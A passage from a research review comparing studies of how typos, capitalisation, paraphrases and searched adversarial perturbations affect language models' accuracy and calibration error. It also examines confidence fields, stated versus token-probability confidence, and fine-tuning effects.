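Training on paraphrases alone kept about 78% of the gain in accuracy, although other changes made up half of the test. Training on searched attacks alone kept about 94%, although such attacks made up only a fifth of the test. These results may reflect transfer, but they don't establish it, because each test mixture includes the kind of change used in training and the table has no separate score for the kinds left out. The ECE column doesn't establish transfer either, because Hiremath and Hiremath don't state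 whether they measured ECE on clean or perturbed questions.

There are also reasons to give these numbers little weight. The description of the experiments doesn't name the language model or the datasets. The main theorem, which is meant to show that a lower score limits the error under the worst perturbation, fails on a simple case. A model that gives each side of a fair coin 50%, however the question is worded, has an error of 50% on every wording. Its answers never change and its entropy is high, so its score is negative. The theorem would then put its error on the worst wording below its error on the original wording, but the two are equal.

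### Why the results differ

Strength of perturbation explains a good deal. These are the rises in ECE that the three measurement studies report, without any correction, beside the loss of accuracy:

| Test | Accuracy lost | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| French alterations, high severity, mean of six models | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |
| 20% typos on e-SNLI, Tev1-0.8B | 10.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 20% typos on HANS, Tev1-0.8B | 13.3 points | 6.9 points |
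| Capitals, Laya | 18 points | 9.0 points |

ECE rose by a third to a half as much as accuracy fell. This ratio is rough because the studies compute ECE differently and the figures for typos have wide intervals. The French result and the capitals result are consistent, because a clean-text correction looks excellent when the alterations lower accuracy by one point but leaves a large error when they lower it by 18. If the French benchmark had included capitals or heavier typos, its temperatures would probably have worked less well.

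The value a tester uses as confidence can affect measured calibration more than the perturbation does. Laya-type models return a field called "confidence" as well as the probability of each option. Delaunay found that in four of the five audited models this field is one minus the normalized entropy of the probabilities. With probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the field is 0.632. Khan and Misri found a similar field in Laya. Its ECE was 30.7% when they treated it as a probability, compared with 7.2% for the top option's probability on the same answers. That difference is larger than the effect of any perturbation in these studies.

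A model's stated confidence can be better or worse calibrated than its token probabilities, depending on the dataset. Delaunay measured the confidence of Gemma4-8B, a general language model, both from the probability of its answer token and from numbers it wrote out. On HANS, the ECE was 14.4% for the token probability and 37.8% for the stated number. On e-SNLI the order reversed, with 28.6% for the token probability and 4.5% for the stated number. The stated figures come from half as many questions, but chance can't explain gaps of this size. CaliDist also affected the two measures differently, improving the calibration of the commercial models' token probabilities but doing almost nothing for their stated confidence. A defense tested on one measure of confidence therefore needs a new test before it is used on another.

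Fine-tuning made Maya-v1 more accurate and better calibrated than Laya on both clean text and text in capitals, but its lead in macro-ECE narrowed from 11.4 points on clean text to 5.8 on capitals. Its accuracy was 87% on the full collection of clean questions and 75% in capitals, a loss of perhaps 12 points. Its macro-ECE rose by 14.6 points, more than Laya's, even though Laya lost more accuracy. We would expect this if fine-tuning taught the model how confident to be on ordinary text like its training data. Khan and Misri tested only one fine-tuned model in detail here, so the pattern may not be general.

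Judging by Cox and colleagues' results for Llama 2, training on human feedback seems to make a model depend more on the wording of a question, so averaging over paraphrases can help more. Tests on base models would therefore understate both the problem and the value of this kind of defense for chat models. The French benchmark doesn't separate the two effects. All three Gemma models were instruction-tuned, and their ECE on clean text was far higher than that of the Qwen models, but their temperatures transferred just as well.
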